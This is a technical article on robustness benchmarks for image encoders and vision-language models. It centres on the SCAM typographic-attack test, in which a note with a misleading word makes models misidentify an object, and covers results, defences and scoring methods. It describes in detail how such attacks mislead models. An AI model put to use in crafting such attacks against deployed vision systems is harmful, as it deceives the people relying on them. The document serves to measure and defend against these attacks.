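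The two-way choice also makes high scores easier to get. When the note is blank, a model only has to score "clock" above "taxi" for the picture of the clock. A NoSCAM score of 99% doesn't mean the model could pick the right label from all 660, and it isn't comparable with 76% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a longer list, an attacked model might also choose a third object, which this test can't record.

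Evaluators give generative models the same choice by asking what the image shows, with the object and the word as options (a) and (b), and telling the model to reply with only the letter. This avoids having to interpret free-form replies, but it also prevents the model from giving the best answer, which would be "a clock, with a note that reads 'taxi'".

### Results for contrastive encoders

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive encoders on images containing notes. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower when the notes had handwritten words than when they were blank, and 36 points lower when the words were typed. OpenAI's encoders did much worse than average.

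| Encoder | Blank note (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Typed word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-32 | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16 | 97.6 | 39.7 | 20.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16-512 | 99.7 | 85.7 | 81.1 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. B and L are model sizes, the next number is the patch width in pixels, and a final number such as 336 is the width of the input image.

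OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 fell from nearly perfect accuracy to well below chance when the images included misleading writing. The same CLIP model scored 88.9% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so a good result there does not guarantee that a model can resist misleading text on a sticky note.

Bigger notes misled the encoders more, as in the banana example, but encoder size had no noticeable effect on robustness. Patch size seems to matter more. Encoders with smaller patches were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because smaller patches capture finer strokes. OpenAI's ViT-B-32, for example, did far better than its ViT-B-16, which has smaller patches. Legibility doesn't seem to be the only factor, because higher input resolution should also make text easier to read, yet it lowered the score of OpenAI's ViT-L-14 by six points and raised the SigLIP encoder's by four.

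SigLIP's advantage is harder to explain because SigLIP differs from CLIP in both training method and data. In one comparison that used the same captioned training images for both, SigLIP-type encoders averaged 75.8% with handwritten words and CLIP-type encoders averaged 69.0%. Each average covers just two models, and the smaller pair differed by one point while the larger pair differed by twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the training method itself helps.

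### Handwritten and typed words

Typing a word onto an image takes much less work than photographing a handwritten note, and Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that such synthetic attacks closely match real ones. Among encoders that scored over 90% with blank notes, the two versions of the attack had the same outcome on about 85% of images. Where the outcomes differed, typing was usually the stronger attack. On average, 154 images misled the encoder only when the word was typed, and 18 only when it was handwritten.

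So typed words exaggerate the problem for contrastive encoders by about ten points on average. They can also change how two encoders compare. With handwritten words, a ViT-B-32 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, scored 74.7% and ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336 scored 74.8%. With typed words, they scored 56.2% and 65.8%, a gap of nearly ten points.

For generative models, by contrast, handwriting was slightly more effective on average. A typed test is enough to show whether a model has this weakness. The photographs are better for estimating how often a real note would mislead it, or for choosing between two similar models.

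### The effect of training data

The OpenCLIP project has trained the same network, ViT-B-16, on many collections of captioned images. Several of these collections come from CommonPool, a large pool of web images, and differ only in how researchers filtered it. DataComp is another filtered selection from that pool.

| Training data | Images seen in training | Blank note (%) | Handwritten word (%) |
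|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 98.4 | 91.8 |
| CommonPool, images related to ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 98.5 | 91.0 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| DataComp, large | 1 billion | 98.2 | 80.1 |
| CommonPool, filtered by LAION's method | 1 billion | 97.6 | 79.2 |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 1 billion | 98.5 | 71.2 |
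| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| DataComp, extra large | 13 billion | 99.1 | 68.4 |

The scores range from 91.8% to 68.4%, although the architecture is the same throughout. OpenAI's own ViT-B-16, trained on its private data, scored 39.7%.

The CLIP-similarity filter keeps an image if OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scores the caption as a good match. That encoder can read text in images, so a picture with its caption's words written in it is likely to pass, and a new model trained on the filtered data would be trained more on reading. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the original encoder's weakness. The results are consistent with this, since the model trained on the filtered data scored nearly 18 points lower than the one trained on unfiltered CommonPool after the same amount of training, but nobody in this comparison measured how much writing the images in each dataset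 contain.

The last two rows are weaker evidence about the effect of training data, because those encoders differ from the others in amount of training as well as in data content. They saw 13 to 34 times as many images, counting repeats.

### Weak models that can't read

Some encoders may score high because they read text poorly and so aren't misled by it, not because they are robust. This seems true of the weakest encoders in Westerhoff and colleagues' results, six small models trained on only 13 million images. They chose the right object 73% to 76% of the time with a blank note and 73% to 77% of the time with a misleading word. The writing made practically no difference to their accuracy, but these models are barely usable.

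Comparing encoders that used the same network and the same DataComp recipe, with different amounts of training, points in the same direction.

| Encoder | Images seen in training | Blank note (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 128 million | 89.8 | 90.6 | −0.9 |
| ViT-B-32 | 13 billion | 98.9 | 79.3 | 19.6 |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 billion | 98.2 | 80.1 | 18.1 |
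| ViT-B-16 | 13 billion | 99.1 | 68.4 | 30.8 |

With more training, both networks became better at recognising objects and much easier to mislead. The small models also lower the average drop. Thirteen of the 99 encoders lost essentially nothing, and without them the drop with handwritten words would average about 30 points instead of 26.

Poor reading probably doesn't explain all the differences in robustness. The CommonPool encoders that each processed a billion images in training all scored between 97% and 99% with blank notes, yet their scores under attack differed by up to 21 points. But the two-way choice is so easy that scores this close to 100% can hide differences in ability. SigLIP's encoders are stronger evidence because they were among the best with blank notes and still scored 81% to 90% with handwritten words. Even so, SCAM doesn't measure reading directly, and SigLIP could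 in principle be good at recognising objects but worse at reading.

An evaluator can check whether an encoder can read the attack words by putting each one on a plain background and testing whether the encoder matches the image to that word or to another. If it does well there and still identifies the object correctly on SCAM, its SCAM score reflects resistance to the text rather than an inability to read it. Until someone runs that check, the 91.8% for one version of CommonPool is a poor reason to choose that training data.

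### Results for generative models

The generative models in the SCAM paper date from 2024 and 2025. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Version from | Blank note (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Typed word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 2024 | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 2024 | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 2024 | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
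| Gemma 3, 4B | 2025 | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 2025 | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 2025 | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 2024 | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The smaller open models were only slightly better than chance once the note had writing on it, while GPT-4o lost less than three points. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes the whole system more robust. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models did much better than the smaller versions. But the 12B Gemma did worse than the 4B one on SCAM, PAINT and RTA-100, and the 90B Llama did worse than the 34B LLaVA. The 34B LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family than the smaller LLaVA models do, so its advantage over them may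 not come from size alone.

On separate tests of reading text in images, the 34B model was the best of the LLaVA family, and it was also the hardest to mislead, so poor reading doesn't explain the LLaVA results. A capable language model may be able to distinguish the note from the object. However, Kimura and colleagues reported that models that were better at reading text were easier to mislead. Reading skill alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a generative model is.

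When Westerhoff and colleagues added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, the models remained about as vulnerable as before. Lu and colleagues tried a more elaborate version, in which the model inspects the image for suspicious text or logos before answering. With handwritten SCAM words, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 89.4% for InternVL3.5-8B but lowered it from 92.9% to 86.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B.

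One possible reason is that the image encoder in many of these systems does not receive the prompt. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that also receives instructions. The instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" markedly improved its accuracy on ImageNet photographs with the wrong class name typed across the middle.

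### A safer encoder in LLaVA

All the LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, the encoder that fell to 33.9%. To test whether a more robust encoder would help, Westerhoff and colleagues trained a copy of an older version, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336, which had scored 74.8% on its own. They otherwise followed the original training procedure closely.

| Test set | LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder (%) | LLaVA with the CLIPA encoder (%) |
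|---|---|---|
| NoSCAM (blank note) | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| SCAM (handwritten word) | 54.7 | 45.5 |
| SynthSCAM (typed word) | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| PAINT | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| RTA-100 | 48.3 | 47.3 |

The new version was no more robust. Its accuracy under attack on SCAM was nine points lower, but it was also less accurate with blank notes, so handwriting caused about the same loss, 44 points against 42 for the original. It also did worse on several general tests, which suggests that the new encoder fitted less well into a training procedure designed for the old one. The team used one small language model and didn't tune the training, and they present the experiment as preliminary.

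Another reason to expect poor transfer is that an encoder's SCAM score depends on the single vector that represents the whole image, whereas a generative model often uses the separate vectors for all the patches. An encoder could therefore keep the writing from dominating the whole-image vector while its patch vectors still let the language model read the word.

Changing the encoder can help a generative model withstand typographic attacks, even though the encoder's own SCAM score does not reliably predict how the generative model will do. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, switched off text-focused attention heads in the encoders of several generative models, and the models then answered questions about attacked images more accurately.

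### Newer models and harder tests

There don't seem to be any published SCAM scores for models released in 2026. Lu and colleagues published the most recent results in August 2026, for slightly older systems. They also used two harder sets: SceneTAP, which places misleading text where it fits naturally into the scene, and a set they call SELF, which uses misleading text that a generative model composed for each image.

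| Model | SCAM, handwritten (%) | SceneTAP (%) | SELF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored close to the maximum on SCAM but got nearly half of the SELF questions wrong. Some of those questions may be hard even without an attack. In the 600-image experiment, a third of the images came from SELF, and Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% on the clean versions. Even if they got all the other clean images right, they must have averaged at least 67% on the clean SELF images. Most of their errors on SELF therefore come from the added text.

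Lee and colleagues' study of AI-generated images covers newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. Written labels and false file paths often reversed the models' answers, usually more easily when they reasoned first. In an older Qwen series, the larger models were more accurate on clean images but tended to be easier to mislead, unlike the LLaVA models on SCAM. The study's error rates aren't comparable with SCAM's, because a file path can be reasonable evidence of where an image came from, while a note reading "taxi" is no evidence that a clock is a taxi. The study still shows that misleading text remains a problem for current models, at least when appearance alone doesn't settle the question.

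SCAM is still a good choice for contrastive encoders, preferably with results reported for all three versions of each image. For a strong generative model, a high SCAM score is only a first check, and SceneTAP or SELF will reveal more. Testing whether the model can still read when the question requires it also helps, since a model that ignored all writing would do very well on SCAM but be useless for reading road signs. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduces RIO-Bench, a benchmark with pairs of questions about the same scene, one that requires reading the text and one that requires ignoring it. The recent models and defences tested on it failed to do both well.

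## Running the test so that scores are comparable

GPT-4o scored 99.6% on 625 ImageNet photographs when it chose from four lettered options for each, but 74.7% on the same photographs when it was given a list of all 1,000 classes and asked for a name (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*). Class names, image size and prompt wording also change a model's score, so two scores are comparable only if the evaluators made all these choices the same way.

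### The candidate list

A model that guesses at random among *K* classes is right 1/*K* of the time.

| Candidates | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | SCAM | 50% |
| 16 | LAION-C, a set of heavily distorted images | 6.25% |
| 200 | ImageNet-R | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.1% |

An evaluator can correct an accuracy *a* for guessing among *K* candidates by computing (*a* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*). A score of 60% becomes 20% with two candidates and 57% with sixteen. The correction doesn't make the two tests equally hard, because difficulty also depends on which wrong answers are listed. Kisel and colleagues gave four generative models the same photographs with different wrong options.

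| Wrong options | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) | InternVL3.5 (%) | LLaVA-OneVision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three random classes | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| three classes with similar names | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| three classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| all 999 other classes | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 |

The four models score within half a point of each other with random options, but 32 points separate the best from the worst with the full list. The full-list prompt also asked for a class name instead of a letter, so the extra options may not explain the whole drop in scores. Similar names are a poor guide to how hard options are to tell apart, since the nearest names to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which look nothing like it.

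The candidate list matters most for ImageNet-R. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* that most of the generative models they tested scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on ImageNet-R and 77.2% on ImageNet, while Llama 3.2 scored 65.1% and 49.2%. Both models scored lower on ImageNet-Sketch, which keeps all 1,000 classes, than on ImageNet.

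ImageNet-R has fewer and more distinct classes than ImageNet, so these figures don't mean that paintings are easier to recognise than photographs. A fair baseline is accuracy on the 10,000 validation photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, with the model choosing among those 200 classes for both photographs and renditions. The evaluator deletes the other 800 class sentences for a contrastive encoder, or ignores the other 800 outputs for an ImageNet classifier. Otherwise, the model can mistake a photograph for one of the other 800 classes, an error that the shorter list rules out for renditions.

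### Class names and sentence templates

For a contrastive encoder, evaluators usually write several sentences per class and average their vectors. If *T* is the set of templates, *s*(*c*) is template *s* filled in with class name *c*, and *e* is the text network, the vector for class *k* is

$$t_k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} e(s(c_k)).$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the original CLIP paper, reports that putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the class name alone. Averaging over 80 prompt templates added another 3.5 points.

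The effect persists in newer encoders. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured it for SigLIP 2 in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, comparing the names in WordNet, the dictionary-like database behind ImageNet's classes, with names that OpenAI rewrote for CLIP.

| Class names | Sentence | SigLIP 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | name alone | 81.1 |
| OpenAI | name alone | 83.5 |
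| OpenAI, revised | "a … in a video game" | 80.0 |
| OpenAI, revised | "itap of a …" ("I took a picture") | 84.5 |
| OpenAI | average of seven templates | 85.0 |

These choices can reverse a ranking. SigLIP 2 beat an OpenCLIP encoder by 0.6 points with the averaged templates but lost to it by 2.7 points with the video-game sentence.

Many of the errors come from class names that mean something else out of context. "Crane" is both a bird and a machine, and "sorrel" is a horse's colour in ImageNet but more commonly a plant. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) gives the example of "tusker", where the model chooses "Asian elephant" instead, partly because "tusker" doesn't include the word "elephant".

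Evaluators can legitimately use better class names, but choosing them by their scores on the test images is tuning on the test set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* reports that an encoder gets 100% on "canoe" if the evaluator calls the class "kayak", because the photographs are mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues found that the best template for "polecat" was "a origami polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best, although the class contains no origami and only about a third of its labels are correct. Picking the best template for each class raised SigLIP 2's overall accuracy to 90.0%, but five of those points come from using the test labels to choose the templates.

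Templates may also raise scores more on one test set than on another. Three of the seven standard templates mention art, origami or video games, and the search terms used to collect ImageNet-R included "origami" and "video game". An encoder tested with these templates could have an advantage on ImageNet-R over one tested only with "a photo of a".

### Resolution and cropping

Most encoders take a square image of a fixed size, so software first shrinks the picture and usually cuts off its edges. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, varied these steps on the ImageNet validation set. Moving the crop sideways made little difference to any model, but changing the scale or resolution did more harm. One model, a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels, did better at 336 pixels than at its original 224.

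However, higher resolution doesn't always help, as the mixed results on SCAM showed. Cropping is a particular risk in typographic tests because a crop that removes the note also removes the attack.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

A model may also have trained on ImageNet's labels. Vishniakov and colleagues compared two architectures, each trained in two ways. The supervised models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, then had a final round of training (fine-tuning) on labelled photographs of the usual 1,000 classes. The CLIP-type encoders trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and were not fine-tuned.

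| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 85.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | supervised | 85.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 67.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP | 66.3 |

The supervised models did better on five of the seven robustness sets in the study, and the CLIP-type encoders did better on the other two, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues think the supervised models probably benefited from being fine-tuned on the classes that all seven sets share.

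Kisel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They relabelled 31,250 validation photographs and found 1,894 that show a single ImageNet class different from the original label. EVA-02, a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, had the highest accuracy of their 13 models on the original labels (90.1%), but it matched the new labels on only 26.8% of these 1,894 photographs. InternVL3.5 matched them on 39.0%, although its accuracy on the original labels was only 64.3%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to teach a model the dataset's labelling patterns, including its mistakes.

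But the supervised models started about 18 points ahead on clean photographs, so they would probably have scored higher on most variants anyway. The two groups were also trained on different images, and web collections contain many drawings. The study therefore can't show how much of either result is due to fine-tuning. Its practical advice is to use the supervised ConvNeXt for images similar to ImageNet's and a CLIP model for very different ones.

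### Prompts and answers for generative models

An evaluator can give a generative model a few lettered options, give it the full list of class names, or let it answer freely and then match the reply to a class. Kisel and colleagues tried the last two methods on all 31,250 photographs and scored the answers against the original labels.

| Model | Full list, exact match (%) | Full list, nearest class (%) | Free answer, nearest class (%) | Replies not on the list (%) |
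|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 26.8 |

Models often give answers outside the list they were told to choose from, and exact matching marks all of these wrong. The alternative is to turn the reply and the class names into vectors with a text encoder and pick the most similar name. The first two columns come from identical replies, so the change in scoring alone gave LLaVA-OneVision nine more points. When models answered freely, LLaVA-OneVision overtook InternVL3.5.

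Some earlier studies instead searched the reply for a class name. A simple search can find "hen" in "kitchen" and miss "sofa" because ImageNet's label is "studio couch". Text encoders make fewer such mistakes, but Qwen3-VL's free answers still scored anywhere from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether the evaluators used sentence templates. Kisel and colleagues picked the encoder that scored best for each model on the same photographs used in the test, so their free-answer scores are probably a little too high.

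Another approach is to compute the probability of every class name and choose the most probable one. This rules out replies that aren't class names, but with 1,000 classes it takes about 1,000 times as long as generating one answer.

Lettered options avoid the matching problem, but a model may be biased towards a particular letter. Kisel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the options in different orders. Requiring the models to reply with a class number from the full list, instead of a name, lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the 625-image subset from 42.6% to 7.7%, and GPT-4o's from 74.2% to 70.2%.

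Evaluators also need a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 images correctly and declines to answer 50. Its accuracy is 70% if refusals count as errors and 73.7% if they are excluded. Counting them as errors seems better, because otherwise a model could raise its score by declining the hard images. The prompt in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instructs models to guess when uncertain and never to apologise, and allows one reply per image with no retries.

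Sending several images in one request saves money but can distort the results. With ten images per request, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The order of the images affects even stronger models. When all the images in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give every image the same label. Image collections often have one folder per class, so a script that reads them in order could inflate accuracy in this way.

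### VLM-RobustBench

In class-list tests, models only identify what an image shows. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests whether they can still answer other questions about a damaged image. It alters the images in two existing sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench tests general perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions in 30 subjects, with ten options each. The team used 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models and based their main results on nine that answer with only a letter.

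How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much it lowered scores. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest "glass blur", which is barely visible, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3. The worst setting for every model was enlarging the image sixfold, which lowered scores by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resampling disturbs the small patches into which the encoders divide an image, but they didn't test this directly. This possibility is another reason to report how the software resizes images.

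Some of the drops in score may not be failures, because the questions and the answers marked as correct stayed the same when the images were changed. Flipping an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours can change the correct answer to a question about colour.

VLM-RobustBench also measures how much the models need the image at all. Saxena and colleagues removed the images and defined visual gain as the resulting loss of accuracy. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could often answer from the text alone. They then expressed each drop as a share of visual gain:

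$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{no image}}}.$$

Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean images and 40.0% with none. Enlarging the images sixfold lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of what it gained from having the image. On MMMU-Pro, the alterations slightly raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on average. But that model gained only 7.1 points from clean images, so it appeared robust mostly because it made little use of them.

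### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample of the images that its makers could have collected, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. At 70% accuracy on SCAM's 1,162 images, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,162), or 0.0134, so the margin is 2.6 points either way. On PAINT's 110 images, it is 8.6 points. At 90% on the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R, it is only 0.3.

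The formula gives too small a margin of error if the images aren't independent. For example, the mirrored copies in ImageNet-Sketch add little information, and ten photographs of the same object provide little more than one photograph does.

Repeating a test on the same images measures only the random variation between runs. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on their 625 photographs and report a margin of 0.2 points, which does not include the margin of about 3.4 points from the choice of photographs.

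The number of images or questions behind a score is also worth checking, because it may differ from the stated number. Saxena and colleagues report a sample of 532 MMMU-Pro questions, but no number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to the 31.5% they report for Qwen3-VL-4B. All nine models' clean scores would fit a sample of 324, which has a margin of error of about five points.

When two models are tested on the same images, comparing their separate margins of error wastes information. Suppose model A gets 813 of SCAM's 1,162 images right and model B gets 837, a difference of about two points. If the models had been tested on different images, the margin of error on that difference would be 3.7 points, and B's lead could easily be luck. Because the images were the same, the evaluator can use a paired test, such as McNemar's, which counts only the images that exactly one model got right.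 If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such an image right.

| Images only A got right | Images only B got right | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 42 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 188 | 212 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The total scores are the same in both rows. In the first, the models rarely disagree and B is usually right when they do, so B is probably better. In the second, they disagree so often that a lead of 24 images is only weak evidence that B is better. Evaluators therefore need to keep each model's answer for every image as well as the totals.

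The same test can compare one model's answers on clean and altered images. With mild glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B went from right to wrong on about 92 of the 869 MMBench questions and from wrong to right on about 20, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### What to report

For others to compare a score with their own, the report of a test should state:

- the version of the test set, the number of images scored and any that the evaluator left out
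- the candidate list, including how the evaluator chose the wrong options, and the matching list for clean photographs
- the class names and templates, and whether anyone chose them using the test images
- the input resolution and the method of resizing and cropping
- the model's exact version, and whether it trained on ImageNet's labels
- for a generative model, the full prompt, the settings for generating text, the number and order of images per request, and the rules for refusals and replies not on the list
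- the margin of error and, for two models, how many images each got right that the other got wrong

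## Turning accuracies into a measure of robustness

Researchers test a model on ordinary photographs and on a shift benchmark, then combine the two accuracies to measure its robustness. There are several ways to combine them, and they can favour different models. In this invented example, model A is more accurate than model B on both test sets, but B does better on three of the four robustness measures.

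| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 63% | A |
| Accuracy on the shifted set | 60% | 50% | A |
| Drop | 16 points | 13 points | B |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 78.9% | 79.4% | B |
| Effective robustness | +18.6 points | +22.5 points | B |

The measures rank the two models differently only because the models differ in clean accuracy. If both had scored 76% on photographs, the one with the higher shifted accuracy would have ranked first in every row. CLIP and the ResNet-101 were unusually simple to compare because both scored 76.2%, but most pairs of models don't have such similar clean accuracies.

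### Shifted accuracy, drop and share retained

If *x* is clean accuracy and *z* is accuracy on the shifted set, the three simplest measures are

$$z, \qquad \text{drop} = x - z, \qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{z}{x}.$$

Shifted accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it reflects general ability as well as robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but they would call the first more robust.

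Researchers still often report accuracy on shifted data as robustness. *CLIMP* (2026), which builds a CLIP-type encoder from Mamba, a newer kind of network, averages accuracy over five ImageNet variants. Its best Mamba encoder scores 35.2%, two points above the best transformer. It leads every transformer by at least eight points on one of the five sets, ImageNet-O, which adds at least 1.6 points to its lead in the average. The best transformer does better than the Mamba encoders on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

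The drop in accuracy partly corrects for general ability, but it can make weak models look more robust than they are, because a model with 10% clean accuracy can't lose more than 10 points. Hard questions have a similar effect because they lower clean accuracy.

Dividing the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy accounts for differences in clean accuracy, and it can reverse a comparison. In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues count how many of the 133 settings lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Gemma-3-12B's largest drop was 32.1 points on MMBench and 9.9 on MMMU-Pro, but 8.3% of settings exceeded the threshold on MMBench, compared with 27.1% on MMMU-Pro. A tenth of the model's clean accuracy was 8.5 points on MMBench and only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro.

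The share of accuracy retained does not account for guessing. A model that falls from 98% to 50% on SCAM's two-way choice has retained 51% of its accuracy, although random guessing would also score 50%. The share is also misleading if the two test sets have different class lists. For CLIP on ImageNet-R, it would be 117%, which is meaningless.

### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has its own measure, which uses error rates, so lower is better. For each corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates *E* at the five strengths *s* and divide by the total for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions:

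$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it gives extra weight to those that AlexNet handled well. Suppose AlexNet gets 90% of noisy images wrong and 45% of brightened ones. Cutting a model's error rate by nine percentage points then lowers its corruption error by 10 points for noise and 20 points for brightness.

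| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |

ResNet-18 makes more errors than VGG-19 on clean photographs and fewer on corrupted ones, so mCE does contain information that clean accuracy lacks. But it still rewards general ability. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each error rate before dividing:

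$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

By this measure, robustness had not improved between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer models made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. But the relative version averages drops in accuracy, so it also makes weak models look more robust than they are.

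Published mCE values aren't always comparable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses the name for an average of error rates that aren't divided by AlexNet's. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) divides by AlexNet's error rates, but takes them from another paper and notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. Saxena and colleagues' "relative corruption error" is a different measure, which divides by what a model gains from having the image.

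### The line between clean and shifted accuracy

To separate robustness from general ability, an evaluator needs to know what shifted accuracy to expect from a given clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 78 "standard" ones that had trained only on the usual ImageNet photographs, without any technique meant to make them robust. They plotted each model's clean accuracy against its shifted accuracy after a logit transformation,

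$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

which turns 50% into 0, 76% into 1.15 and 99% into 4.60. On this scale, the standard models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The *r*² of the fit, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The transformation helps because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Near the ceiling, a single point can mean halving the number of errors, and the logit scale stretches such gains out.

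*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. It used the probit transformation, which has nearly the same shape as the logit.

| Training images | Shifted test set | *R*² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new version of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
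| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
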